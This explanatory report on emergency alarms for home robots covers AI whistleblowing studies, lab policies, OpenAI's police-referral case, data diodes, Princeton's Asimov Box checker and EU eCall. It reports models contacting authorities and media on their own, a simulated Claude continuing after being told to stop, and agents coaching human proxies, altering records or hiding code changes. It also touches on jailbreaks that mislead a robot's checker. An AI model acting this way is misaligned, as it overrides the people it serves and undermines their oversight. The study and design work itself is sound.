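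Martelletti reports in *What Happens When Your AI Assistant Starts Snitching?* that Claude Opus 4 contacted the authorities in 90% of runs and xAI's Grok 4 did so in 100%. Grok 4 also contacted the media in 80% of runs. Martelletti describes the prompt as neutral, but the same post says the test told models to act in the interest of public welfare, so it's unclear how neutral the prompt was. Willison gave several models an email tool and evidence of fraud, and concluded that "they pretty much all will" report it.

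*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that staged many kinds of misconduct and varied the agent's circumstances. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. A system prompt that nudged the agent to act morally raised them substantially. A more complex assignment lowered them, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent more obvious alternatives to reporting.

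The finding about tools is probably the most useful one for robot design. If it carries over to robots, one that can only call the police in an emergency will call them more often than one that can also ask whether everyone is all right, ring a neighbour or pass the matter to a human monitor. The wording of the prompt matters too. If a maker changes it in an over-the-air update for an unrelated reason, the rate of police calls could quickly rise across a whole fleet, even though the alarm itself hasn't changed.

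Most of these tests contain a real crime, so they measure how often a model reports actual wrongdoing. They provide much less evidence about false alerts. In October 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested models with Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to probe other models. In some scenarios they made the supposed misconduct plainly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Models still sometimes tried to report it. The researchers suspected that the models were responding more to the pattern of a whistleblowing story than to any actual harm.

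Those results are out of date as a guide to particular models, because the laboratories have since replaced every model tested. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a newer case, a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem with the leadership. A simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and told Claude to stop, but it kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle.

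The scenario is artificial, as the Bureau points out, and one story can't show how often this happens. But it does reveal a loophole, because a rule against contacting outsiders does not cover an AI that persuades a person to do it. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog include an agent that coached a human proxy, and others that altered records or hid a code change. A robot with no outside line could still tell a visitor that something terrible had happened in the bedroom. This might save a life or ruin an innocent person's, however the alarm hardware is designed.

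### What the laboratories tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both now discourage their models from reporting people on their own initiative. The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, says that Claude should "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option". Claude may object, ask for further authorisation or refuse to take part. It should point the user to the emergency services when somebody's life is at risk, but this does not extend to calling them.

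The constitution says that reporting severe misconduct to an appropriate outside party could in principle be right once Claude had exhausted the other options. But it gives three reasons against doing so for now: Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has not set up any support for AI systems that report people. It also acknowledges that this rule can make Claude behave worse than an exemplary human professional would.

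OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the equivalent document for its models, is blunter. It lists "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" among the goals that a model must not adopt for itself, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples.

The case for allowing reports is strongest when the people in charge are doing wrong. If executives are hiding deaths in a drug trial, an email to their compliance department may only warn them. An AI that processes the company's files might be the only witness that can report the deaths without risking a job. Some of the same reasoning applies to the couple in the kitchen, where the only person the robot could consult may be the attacker.

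However, anyone who can show a model a document can also show it a forged one. A competitor could plant false evidence of fraud in a company's inbox, and the company's own assistant might send it to the regulator. An AI also lacks the context that an employee picks up over years, such as whether an alarming spreadsheet was part of a training exercise. One person's misjudgement usually leads to only one false accusation, but thousands of copies of a model may make the same misjudgement.

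These arguments seem convincing for an agent with an open-ended email account, but they do not rule out an alert channel. The constitution lets Claude report a type of concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to approve this has done so in advance, and an alarm line with a fixed recipient would be such a channel. It is hard to decide who has that authority in a home, since the account holder may be the attacker. The robot's maker would have to authorize the channel in a way that no customer could revoke, and tell everyone in the household about this before they lived with the robot.

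### Reports that pass through a company's staff

Some AI companies have people review cases before the company contacts the police. OpenAI described its process in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*. Software looks for ChatGPT users who appear to be planning to hurt others and sends their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

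This system's most serious known case began two months earlier, in June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged an account for content about gun violence and the company banned it. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to contact the Canadian police, according to The Wall Street Journal. The leaders decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent risk. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the secondary school. OpenAI approached the police after the attack. It later found that the shooter had opened a second account.

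The software worked in this case and the reviewers noticed the danger, but the threshold for referring it to police, "imminent" harm, was poorly suited to chat logs. It suits a dispatcher who must decide whether to send a car tonight, but somebody who fantasises about a shooting in a chat may give no date. It's also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family home over mental health concerns, and had at one point seized guns there that were later returned to their owner.

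OpenAI's own rules were the first to change. Canadian ministers summoned the company and threatened to legislate if it did not act quickly. In late February, OpenAI told them it had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact and said it would improve its detection of banned users who return.

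If OpenAI lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police, it will catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but officers will also visit more people who were writing a crime novel or venting. OpenAI now has an incentive to report too many users, since the public will hear about the next killer it misses but rarely about a needless visit. Legal duties to report would strengthen that incentive.

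Human review would probably have stopped the Philadelphia tip, which contradicted the page it was responding to. Review would also help a robot's alarm line, but the reviewers would have much less time. OpenAI had about eight months between the flag and the attack. A monitor watching an assault through a robot's camera has perhaps a minute, so the maker would need trained staff on duty at all hours. Those staff would also see into people's homes, whereas OpenAI's reviewers see only what users type.

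### From documents to a kitchen

Text tests can rule a model out more easily than they can show it is fit to call the police. A model that reports a company for putting sugar in candy, when the documents state clearly what happened, should not be allowed to call the police based on a blurry video. A model that passes has shown only that it can judge events already described in words. A robot has to work out what happened from images and sound, often with a door or a sofa in the way. Someone giving chest compressions to a person on the floor can look a lot like an attacker.

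The robot would also have to decide whom to believe. In a violent home, the attacker may speak first and say that the other person started it. In a relevant scenario from *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), a hospital doctor learns of misconduct and either stays silent or tells the compliance department, the authorities or a newspaper. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used a similar whistleblowing scenario and found that four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the motives of a person who reported as more prosocial than human respondents did, by 0.59 to 1.59 scale points. The models also rated the person as less competitive and less individualistic.

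The study examined opinions about a written story and did not measure whether the models would act on a report. But the bias is worrying for an emergency alert channel, because a model that assumes people report out of concern for others may be too quick to trust malicious accusations, which abusers do make.

A model may also recognise that a scenario is staged and behave better or more dramatically than it otherwise would. Agrawal and colleagues checked for this and found less awareness of being tested than in comparable earlier work, which makes their results more credible. Still, a robot in a real home would mostly encounter uneventful situations, and written scenarios about dramatic crimes are a poor guide to how it would behave in them.

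The amount of testing needed is also much larger than any of these studies provides. Suppose a model judges n harmless scenes and raises no false alerts. If its true false-alert rate is p per scene and the scenes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives pn ≈ 3, so the test can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above

p ≈ 3/n

An AI that raises no false alerts in 100 harmless scenes could therefore still raise them in 3% of such scenes. In the earlier base-rate example, half of all alerts would be real only if each robot raised at most one false alert every 405,000 days. Demonstrating that rate would take about 1.2 million robot-days without a false alert, or 1,000 robots operating in ordinary homes for more than three years. A maker could collect this record with the alarm disconnected by logging when the AI would have called and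 having people check each case, but 1,000 households would first have to agree to be monitored.

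## One-way hardware links and Princeton's Asimov Box

If an intruder controls the computer an AI runs on, the AI cannot protect an alarm, even if it has passed every test. Hardware can limit how far the intruder gets, and the simplest option is a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. A team at Princeton University wants to put such a link inside robots so that a separate computer can check each movement before the robot makes it. A similar link could connect a robot's main computer to its alarm.

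### How a data diode works

Most data diodes send light through an optical fibre. A light source at one end flickers to represent ones and zeros, and a detector at the other end turns the flickers back into electrical signals. An ordinary fibre link has a source and a detector at each end. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) explains that engineers make a diode by removing the source from one end and the matching detector from the other. Even if an attacker takes over every program on the receiving computer, it has no light source to send data back through the link.

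A firewall also blocks unwanted traffic, but its rules are in software, so an attacker who breaks into it can rewrite them. In *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a manual on industrial systems from the US standards agency NIST, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody can program a diode to carry data both ways. Their typical example is a plant whose control network sends data to the office network through a diode. Managers can see the readings, but a virus on the office network cannot reach the machines.

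Military and intelligence agencies often point the diode the other way, so that data can enter a classified network but not leave it. This keeps the network's secrets safe even after a break-in, whereas a diode that blocks data from less trusted computers prevents those computers from corrupting the system.

Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one that its authors built for about $70. It consists of two small boxes that convert Ethernet to fibre, a fibre splitter, and electrical tape over the receiving box's light source.

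Security agencies from seven countries contributed to *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on connecting industrial systems. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, a summary by a company that sells one-way hardware, highlights the guidance's emphasis on "push-only" links, in which the protected site sends data out and accepts no unsolicited connections. An ordinary push-only link still receives acknowledgements, which a one-way hardware diode blocks.

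### Sending data without replies

Ordinary network protocols depend on replies at almost every step. The fibre converters that Story and den Besten used would not transmit unless they detected incoming light, so the splitter feeds some of the sender's own light back to it. A computer also normally queries the network for the hardware address of the machine it is sending to. No reply can come back through a diode, so the researchers entered the address by hand.

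TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, opens a connection by exchanging messages and resends any data that the other side does not acknowledge. It cannot complete the opening exchange over a diode, so diode software uses UDP, a simpler protocol that sends each packet of data without waiting for a reply.

If a machine requires TCP, engineers add a proxy on each side of the diode. The first proxy sends acknowledgements back to the machine and forwards the data over the diode. The second opens a new connection to the destination and delivers the data. The machine receives an acknowledgement even if the data is then lost on the diode, so a robot using such a proxy could record that it had called for help when its message had reached only the first proxy.

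Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode to find out why packets get lost. In their main Linux tests, 99.99% of the losses occurred because the receiving program was too slow and its memory buffer overflowed. Losses came in clusters, so a second copy sent immediately after the first would probably be lost too. Their program, pydiode, therefore sends a block of 100 packets, then repeats the whole block.

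Error correction needs less extra data than a full second copy. In the simplest version, the sender transmits packets A and B and a third packet that combines them, so the receiver can reconstruct A or B if one is lost. Real schemes do the same with many more packets. Finally, pydiode sends a checksum, a short fingerprint of all the data, which the receiver can use to detect a failed transfer, although it still cannot request another copy.

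The researchers tested pydiode and three existing programs on Linux, with 10,000 transfers of one gigabit for each setting:

| Program and protection | Successful transfers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| netcat, no protection | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast, no error correction, 750 Mbit/s | 76.99% | 1.90 s |
| UDPcast, 32 repair packets per 128, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
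| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, sent once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, sent twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

By the 3/n rule from the previous section, 10,000 transfers without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.03%. An alarm is easier to deliver reliably because its message is tiny and can be sent repeatedly. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of getting lost, three copies would all be lost once in a million alerts. The losses are more likely to be independent if the copies are sent several seconds apart.

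A robot alarm would have to run for years, but the computers at either end of the diode may be less reliable than the diode itself. Story and den Besten's Mac minis repeatedly crashed during long runs, probably because of a bug in the operating system. In one set of tests, they crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours.

### What a data diode does not stop

A diode controls only the direction of data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes protection for data moving between systems with different levels of trust as more than a single appliance between two networks. The agency recommends a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in the data as it moves, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

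These checks are necessary because a diode does not filter out harmful files travelling in the allowed direction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists fixed-format messages between government and military systems among the typical uses of cross-domain technology. A fixed format would also suit an alarm, because the receiver can reject any message with the wrong length or an unknown code. Video is much harder to check, because the programs that decode it are large and complicated.

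Private data can leak the same way. A diode that lets a robot's sensor readings out for monitoring will also let out bedroom video, unless something else stops it. Stouffer and colleagues advise organisations using firewalls to consider making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic. New Zealand's GCSB, the intelligence agency that publishes the government's security manual, recommends monitoring how much data crosses a diode, since a sudden change can indicate malicious activity. Such monitoring would reveal a video stream on a link that normally carries a few bytes, but it would probably miss a spy who leaked a few bits at a time, for example by varying the timing of routine messages.

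A diode also doesn't block attacks that arrive by other routes. Story and den Besten's test computers had ordinary two-way connections for remote management. That was harmless in an experiment, but a forgotten Bluetooth chip in an alarm could let an attacker bypass its diode. Anyone who can open the case can also bypass the diode with a wire, or peel off the tape. Stouffer and colleagues worry about remote industrial sites where little more than a padlock protects the network equipment. A home robot is harder to protect, because the attacker may own it and live with it.

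### The Asimov Box

The Princeton team wants to use a one-way link to check what a robot is about to do. Recent experiments suggest that such checks are needed. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports on five tasks, each tried once, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra connected to a real robot arm. The model drew a Nazi flag on a whiteboard when asked. When asked to wipe an object with a wet tissue, it rubbed a bare computer memory module that was clearly visible in its wrist camera. In another task, it poured water over the module. It didn't warn the user either time.

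Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026) presented their safeguard at Princeton on 17 April in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*. They named it after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional laws of robotics forbid robots from injuring people, and they took its design from nuclear disarmament.

A weapons inspector needs proof that an object is a real warhead, while the country that owns it wants to reveal nothing else. Inspectors have traditionally relied on an information barrier, which Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe as a set of measures that allow unclassified measurements of a classified object. But neither side can trust a machine that the other built alone, because the owner fears that it will leak the design and the inspector fears that it will approve a fake. The Princeton slides show the Trusted Radiation Identification System, which has a "red" side and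 a "black" side. The two parties supply complementary parts for it.

In the Asimov Box, the black side contains the robot's language model, which takes instructions from the user and is meant to be helpful. It plans a sequence of commands for the actuators, the motors that move the robot. These commands travel over a one-way link to the red side, where a separate checker applies safety rules without ever receiving the user's prompt. The checker then sends the commands to the actuators, sometimes after changing them.

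Hiding the prompt from the checker is a clever defence against the film-script trick that Barez described. The story about a film may persuade the language model, but the checker receives only a plan to swing an arm at somebody's head. However, hiding the prompt also removes innocent explanations, such as that the person on the floor needs chest compressions. A checker that receives only arm movements would also have to detect that a series of pen strokes will become a Nazi flag.

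The one-way link does not protect the checker from its input. If the checker is a language model and the plan contains text, an intruder on the black side could write a plan designed to mislead it. A strict format for commands would make this harder.

### How the checker decides

The checker's software, KnowDanger, combines several existing methods. The first, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a way of turning a model's uncertain answer into a set of answers that probably includes the right one. Its designers start with n test cases whose correct answers they know. For each case they calculate a score:

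s = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the correct answer)

They sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose as a threshold q the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. In a new case, the prediction set contains every answer y for which

1 − p(y) ≤ q

where p(y) is the probability the model gives to y. With 99 test cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score, and the set will include the correct answer at least 90% of the time. If the set contains too many answers, the robot asks for help.

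This guarantee holds only if the new case resembles the test cases, as if someone had drawn all of them at random from the same pool. An attacker picks unusual cases on purpose, so the 90% figure may not hold against the people the box is meant to stop.

The second method, IntroPlan, uses a knowledge base to discard unreasonable interpretations. A third, Mind Palace, decides whether another test is worthwhile by estimating the value of the information it would provide:

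value of information = P(the decision changes) × impact

The robot runs the test only if this value exceeds the number of points it loses by doing so. Suppose a reading has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous shipment, stopping it is worth 1,000 points, and the robot loses one point by taking the reading. The value is then 500 points, so the robot should take the reading.

The Princeton team demonstrated such a test with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The instruction was to put "the metal cube" in a shipping container, but the set-up included two metal cubes, one aluminium and one uranium. It also included a Geiger counter, which can detect the uranium's radiation, and a scale, which can help because uranium is about seven times as dense as aluminium. KnowDanger can order a measurement, add the result to its existing information and check the plan again.

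The uranium example suits the method unusually well because a cheap instrument can distinguish uranium from aluminium. No instrument can detect whether a kitchen knife is meant for cutting carrots or for murder. The readings must also reach the checker by a route the black side cannot alter, or a hijacked main computer could report uranium as aluminium. The slides do not specify that route.

The slides, marked revision 0.4, also give no success rates and no results from people trying to defeat the box, and no accompanying paper seems to have appeared. The slides do show that the team has a coherent architecture and a demonstration. *The Lab*, a page listing the projects of Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, calls the box "a robust defense" against misuse, but for now that describes a goal.

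### Adding an alert to the silent drop

When the checker judges a plan unsafe or cannot verify it, the flow chart ends in a "silent drop", meaning the robot does not carry out the plan and no one is notified. An attacker who gets no explanation learns less about the rules, but can still watch whether the robot moves and keep trying.

An alert could bring in someone to stop the hijacker. The checker is well placed to send it, because it has direct evidence of the attempt and is separate from the hijacked computer. The checker drops both unsafe plans and plans it cannot verify, but the two should not trigger the same alert. A plan might be unverifiable only because someone asked the robot to carry an unlabelled box, which is no reason to send the police. The checker could log unverifiable plans, and alert a human monitor only after, say, three unsafe plans in ten minutes.

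An intruder who hijacked a fleet could exploit this rule by making the robots submit unsafe plans, so a human monitor should screen these alerts before they reach an emergency call centre. But the monitor would have little information. The checker can detect that the robot planned to swing its arm, but not who asked for this or why, so a break-in could look the same as a child asking for a boxing match.

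The box would not help the woman in the kitchen, because the robot stands still while her partner attacks her, so no dangerous plan reaches the checker. It could help when a stranger steers the robot around the flat, provided that every motor command has to pass through the red side.

### An alarm module for a home robot

The kitchen scene needs an alarm that responds to events around the robot. One hypothetical design has a main computer, a one-way link, a small sealed controller, and a battery and mobile modem that only the alarm uses.

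1. The main computer detects a possible emergency and writes a 16-byte message with a code for the type of emergency, a counter and a checksum.
2. An optocoupler, a small component in which an LED shines on a light detector, carries the message to the controller. At 9,600 bits per second this takes less than 20 milliseconds. The main computer repeats the message every five seconds for a minute, since it cannot receive an acknowledgement.
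3. The controller rejects any message with the wrong length, code or checksum. A valid one starts a countdown. A HELP button wired directly to the controller skips the countdown.
4. The controller adds the robot's identity and a digital signature, turns on the modem and sends the alert to a monitoring firm.

The diode lets data flow only into the module, so someone who breaks in through the alarm's radio cannot go on to reach the rest of the robot, including its cameras and motors. An intruder who controls the main computer can still send the module any data. Protection against that has to come from the controller's short, strict program and from the absence of any wire that would let the main computer switch the module off.

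An intruder can also prevent an alert by never requesting one. A regular "all is well" signal from the main computer would reveal a crash, but an intruder could fake it. During a break-in, only triggers wired directly to the module, such as the button, remain trustworthy. The woman's partner could not use his app to stop an alert she had started with the button, but he could still keep her away from the button or smash the robot.

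Cancelling an alert is also hard to make secure. If people can cancel by telling the robot that they are fine, an intruder on the main computer can cancel the alert too. A cancel button on the module would prevent that, but the violent partner could press it. The monitoring firm could take a cancellation into account but still send help when the alert came from the HELP button.

The battery matters because a hijacked computer, or someone who unplugs the charger, may cut off the robot's power. Suppose the battery holds 2,000 milliamp-hours. A modem that stays connected and draws an average of 2 milliamps would empty it in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the modem stays off and the controller draws 0.05 milliamps, the same battery would last about four and a half years, ignoring the charge it loses with age. Attackers also can't reach the modem over the air while it is off. However, the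 modem takes time to connect during an emergency, and it needs regular test messages to show that it still works.

### Why the modem has to listen

The radio cannot be made one-way as well, because a mobile modem must receive before it can send. On a 4G network, it first listens for signals from nearby masts to find the right frequency and synchronise its clock. It then reads the broadcast settings that specify when and how a device may ask for access, and transmits a short request. The mast replies with a time slot and a timing correction.

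The timing correction is necessary because radio waves take time to travel. For a modem five kilometres from the mast, the round trip takes about 33 microseconds, and without a correction its signal could overlap with those of other phones. The network then normally sends a random number, which the SIM card must combine with a secret key to prove its identity. Emergency calls can sometimes skip this check, but the modem still needs the timing information and a time slot. Without a receiver, it would get neither permission to transmit nor the timing it needs to do so.

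The module's radio therefore has to be two-way, even though the link into the module can be one-way. Some distress beacons have transmit-only radios, but they do not use a mobile network.

A modem that receives signals also runs complicated software to process them, and an attacker with a fake mast might find a flaw in that software. The designer could put a second diode between the controller and the modem so a hijacked modem could not alter the controller. The controller would then have to send its commands on a fixed schedule, without knowing whether the modem had connected. A hijacked modem could still discard alerts, but it could not forge new ones because the signing key would remain in the controller. The counter would let the monitoring firm reject copies of old alerts.

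In this arrangement, no confirmation can pass back through the second diode, so the person who pressed the button will not know whether anyone received her alert. The modem could drive a small light of its own, but a hijacked modem could turn the light on without sending anything.

### Repairs without a way in

If a module accepts no data from outside, its maker cannot remotely fix a flaw found in the controller's program after the robot goes on sale, or replace a stolen signing key. A robot's alarm could therefore become more vulnerable with age, as industrial equipment does. Stouffer and colleagues note that older industrial equipment faces a greater risk of attack than equipment with the latest security updates, and that replacing it is sometimes neither affordable nor technically possible.

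The main computer could send updates to the module through the diode, which already carries data in that direction, and the controller would install only software with a valid signature from the maker. This would turn a link for 16-byte messages into a way to replace the module's entire program. A mistake in the signature check would let whoever controlled the main computer take over the module, and anyone who stole the maker's key could rewrite the alarm software in every robot the maker had sold.

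Keeping the program small makes updates less necessary. The core of Story and den Besten's simplest program for sending data through a diode has 44 lines. The lidi program has 3,592 lines of its own but depends on 887,355 lines of other people's code. A controller that recognises a few codes should be closer in size to the first program, and a few specialists could check it thoroughly before the maker seals it.

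The maker can store, say, 15 keys in the controller in advance and move to a new one each year. This limits the damage if a single key leaks from the monitoring firm's records, but it does not help if a thief copies all 15 at the factory.

Otherwise, someone has to service the hardware by hand. At an assumed $100 per visit, repairing a fleet the size of Energize Lab's 68,000 robots would cost $6.8 million, and some owners would never respond. Posting a replacement cartridge would be cheaper, but a violent partner could also remove an alarm that the owner can swap in two minutes. The monitoring firm could at least call the household if the alarm is removed unexpectedly. The maker will need some way to replace the modem in any case, because mobile operators eventually switch off old networks.

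## eCall, the emergency call built into European cars

Since 31 March 2018, every new type of car or light van approved in the European Union has had to include eCall, which dials the emergency number 112 after a serious crash. Tens of millions of these units work only on 2G and 3G networks, which operators are closing, so carmakers already have to deal with alarms that outlast the networks they use.

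The idea for eCall came out of a German youth science competition in 2001, according to *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025) by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), which campaigns for better emergency services. In 2015 the EU passed a law requiring eCall, but only in new types of vehicle, so a model already on the market could stay on sale without it.

### From the crash to the call centre

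The European Commission's *The interoperable EU-wide eCall* outlines how a call begins. *eCall data analysis* (Maas, 2024), a study for the Dutch police and transport authorities, describes what happens at the receiving end.

1. The car's sensors detect a serious crash, for example because an airbag has gone off. Someone in the car can also press a button, as a witness to another driver's accident might.
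2. The eCall unit joins a mobile network and dials 112.
3. Its modem sends a small, fixed package of information, the "minimum set of data". On 2G and 3G this travels as sound over the phone call itself, so nobody can talk until it has arrived.
4. The line opens for speech, and an operator at the emergency call centre asks the people in the car what has happened.
5. The operator decides whether to pass the call to an emergency service. Meanwhile, the Dutch system uses the car's identification number to look up its make and model.
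6. If the line drops, the operator can ring the car back.

On the older networks, the data set is limited to 140 bytes, the same as a single text message. It contains the time, the car's position and direction, some recent positions, and a marker for whether the position is reliable. It also gives the car's identification number, vehicle type, fuel and number of occupants, and records whether a sensor or a person started the call. A test call should have its own label.

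Some of this information is missing or wrong when it arrives. Maas analysed the eCalls that the Dutch 112 exchange logged in December 2023 and accepted 2,150 as actual eCalls. Of these, 84 had no time and one had a date in 2106. Another 33 gave a position at or near zero latitude and longitude, in the sea off West Africa. In all 33 cases the exchange also had a rough position from the mobile masts. A robot would need a similar backup, since satellite positioning works poorly indoors. Its maker could store the home address, including the floor, in the alarm.

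Emergency call centres still have trouble calling cars back, and an operator who cannot do so has to guess whether the driver hung up or passed out. EENA reports that mobile networks block many of the number ranges that cars use. CEPT, which brings together European telecoms regulators, wants the companies that hold these numbers to make sure call centres can dial them from anywhere in Europe.

### A phone that stays off the network

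The 2015 law forbids manufacturers from making the 112 system traceable or tracking it constantly. Anyone who handles the data may use it only for the emergency and must delete it once they no longer need it. The unit must continuously erase its memory, keeping only the last three positions, which are enough to work out the direction of travel. Nobody may access those positions from outside the unit before a call begins.

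The SIM card is dormant until then. A network operator can roughly follow an ordinary phone because it registers with nearby masts all day, but a dormant eCall unit leaves no such record. The robot alarm module described earlier also keeps its modem off, and eCall shows that this is practical in mass production.

After a call, the unit has to stay reachable for a while in case the operator rings back. *Analys av EU:s rapport om äldre eCall i fordon* (Belkow, 2026), a Swedish Transport Agency report, includes a list of proposed requirements for add-on eCall devices that recommends 60 minutes. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1871* (2025) specifies how a built-in unit should behave after a call so that testers can check that it does not remain traceable.

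A dormant alarm can also be broken for years before anybody needs it. eCall units test themselves, and from 2028 new types of car must also let inspectors check eCall at periodic roadworthiness tests. The regulation requires that a test call either be clearly distinguishable from a real one or never reach the call centre. Home robots have no periodic inspection, so somebody would have to notice if an alarm's test messages stopped.

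### The carmaker's own emergency service

Many cars also have an emergency service that connects to a private centre, whose staff can pass the case on to the public centre. In its *eCall fact-sheet* (2015), EENA expected most cars with eCall to have both systems, sometimes in a single device.

Baldini, Brahmi and Carabin (2026) studied older eCall cars for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to Belkow's account, one supplier estimated that about 20 million vehicles in the EU had a private service at the end of 2024. Those vehicles call the private service by default and use 112 as the fallback. Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen are among the brands that generally fit both services, while Hyundai, Renault and Toyota use only 112.

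The 112 service is free, while the private service may require a subscription and is not supported in some EU countries. *eCall 112 Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Austrian transport ministry (BMIMI), explains that drivers may use another system if the country's emergency services accept it and the car automatically switches to 112 when that system fails.

The law also requires manufacturers to design the two systems so that they cannot exchange personal data. But the dormant SIM protects drivers only from tracking through the 112 system. If the car has a second, permanent connection for navigation or an app, the maker may be able to collect the car's location through that connection. Similarly, a robot maker could truthfully promise that its alarm never tracks anyone, even though the robot sends telemetry over its ordinary Wi-Fi all day.

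A private centre can filter out mistaken calls before they reach 112, but it adds another handover. In the United Kingdom, the RAC Foundation's *Spoiler Alert* (2025) describes private centres passing on crash data by voice because the public system has limited ability to process it. Most emergency call centre staff there reported little or no formal training in eCall.

### Most eCalls are false

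EU countries reported 658,392 eCalls in 2023, 56% more than in 2021, according to the European Commission's *The effectiveness of the implementation of the single European emergency number '112'* (2024). The Commission counts an emergency call as false if it leads to no intervention or assistance, unless it reports an event that responders are already handling.

EENA collected figures from 15 countries for 2024, and only 53,682 of the 356,746 eCalls (15%) were for real emergencies. The share varied widely by country. All 18 eCalls in Malta were real, while 98.3% of the 15,626 in Portugal were false. Some of that gap may come from differences in how countries count. 5GAA (2024), an industry group for connected cars, cites an earlier EENA report of false-alarm rates "sometimes above 90%" to question whether eCall delivers the benefits studies predicted.

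People also make many false calls. In Portugal, 72% of all emergency calls in 2023 were false by the Commission's definition. eCalls still made up only about 0.4% of the 176 million calls to 112 that year.

These figures help check the earlier calculation about robots, in which 2.4% of alerts were real. If 35 million cars had eCall in 2023, which is a rough assumption, and 85% of that year's calls were false, each car sent a false eCall about once every 60 years, compared with once every 27 years for the imaginary robot. So even a machine that uses crash sensors and a button, and rarely makes a mistake, can produce mostly false alerts. The rate of false calls is probably higher for cars that call 112 directly, because many other cars call a private centre first.

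A few faulty devices can also make up a large share of the calls. In Maas's original set of 2,847 Dutch eCalls, the whole country's total for the month, 686 (24%) came from three SIM cards. Their identification number was an obvious placeholder, and Maas could not tell whether the devices had sent it or the receiving system had inserted it. A call centre could limit the damage by flagging any device that calls more than a few times a day, though it would have to keep answering in case one of the calls was real.

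Call centres respond to false calls by asking for confirmation, which EENA considers a problem because eCall is most valuable when everyone in the car is unconscious. An operator who sends help only after somebody speaks will miss the people who need it most, and the eCall achieves nothing if the operator waits for a passer-by to call too. An operator who hears silence after a robot detects a fall would face the same choice, but could check a second sensor's reading if the robot had sent it.

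### How many lives it saves

The Commission estimates that eCall can make emergency responses 40% faster in towns and 50% faster in the countryside, and reduce deaths by at least 4% and severe injuries by 6%. About 28,000 people died on EU roads in 2012, the year the Commission uses, so 4% would be about 1,120 lives a year. The Commission made this forecast before the law took effect. EENA says experience has proved that eCall can save lives, but gives no measured count of lives saved.

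A more recent Swedish estimate finds a much smaller benefit. Transport Analysis (2024), a government agency, looked at roughly 800,000 cars and light trucks in Sweden that would lose eCall if the old networks closed. It calculated that working eCall in all of them would prevent one to four deaths and 10 to 32 serious injuries from 2028 to 2032. This estimate also comes from a model and depends on assumptions about how many cars remain on the road.

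The benefit of eCall may be small because somebody can still phone after most crashes. According to EENA's *eCall* page, eCall may be the only way to reach 112 in accidents with no witnesses and when injuries prevent the victim from communicating. These conditions are common when an older person falls at home alone. A robot alarm could therefore help in a larger share of real emergencies than eCall does, even if it had more false alerts.

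### Older cars and closing networks

The Commission expected eCall to cost less than €100 per car when the law took effect, but keeping it working could be harder. The European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026) warns that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall if countries do not coordinate the closure of their 2G and 3G networks. Baldini and colleagues estimated that 66.8 million cars would have 2G and 3G eCall units by the end of 2027.

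New cars are moving to a version that uses 4G and 5G. It can send more information, and does so without interrupting the conversation. The rules arrive in stages:

| From | New types of car | All new cars that the eCall law covers | Emergency call centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Must have 4G or 5G eCall | Older version still allowed | Must accept the new version |
| 1 January 2027 | Must meet the 2024 standards and new rules for back-up power | Must have 4G or 5G eCall | Must accept both versions while a 2G or 3G network remains |
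| 1 January 2028 | Must allow eCall checks at roadworthiness tests | Must meet the 2024 standards | No new rule |

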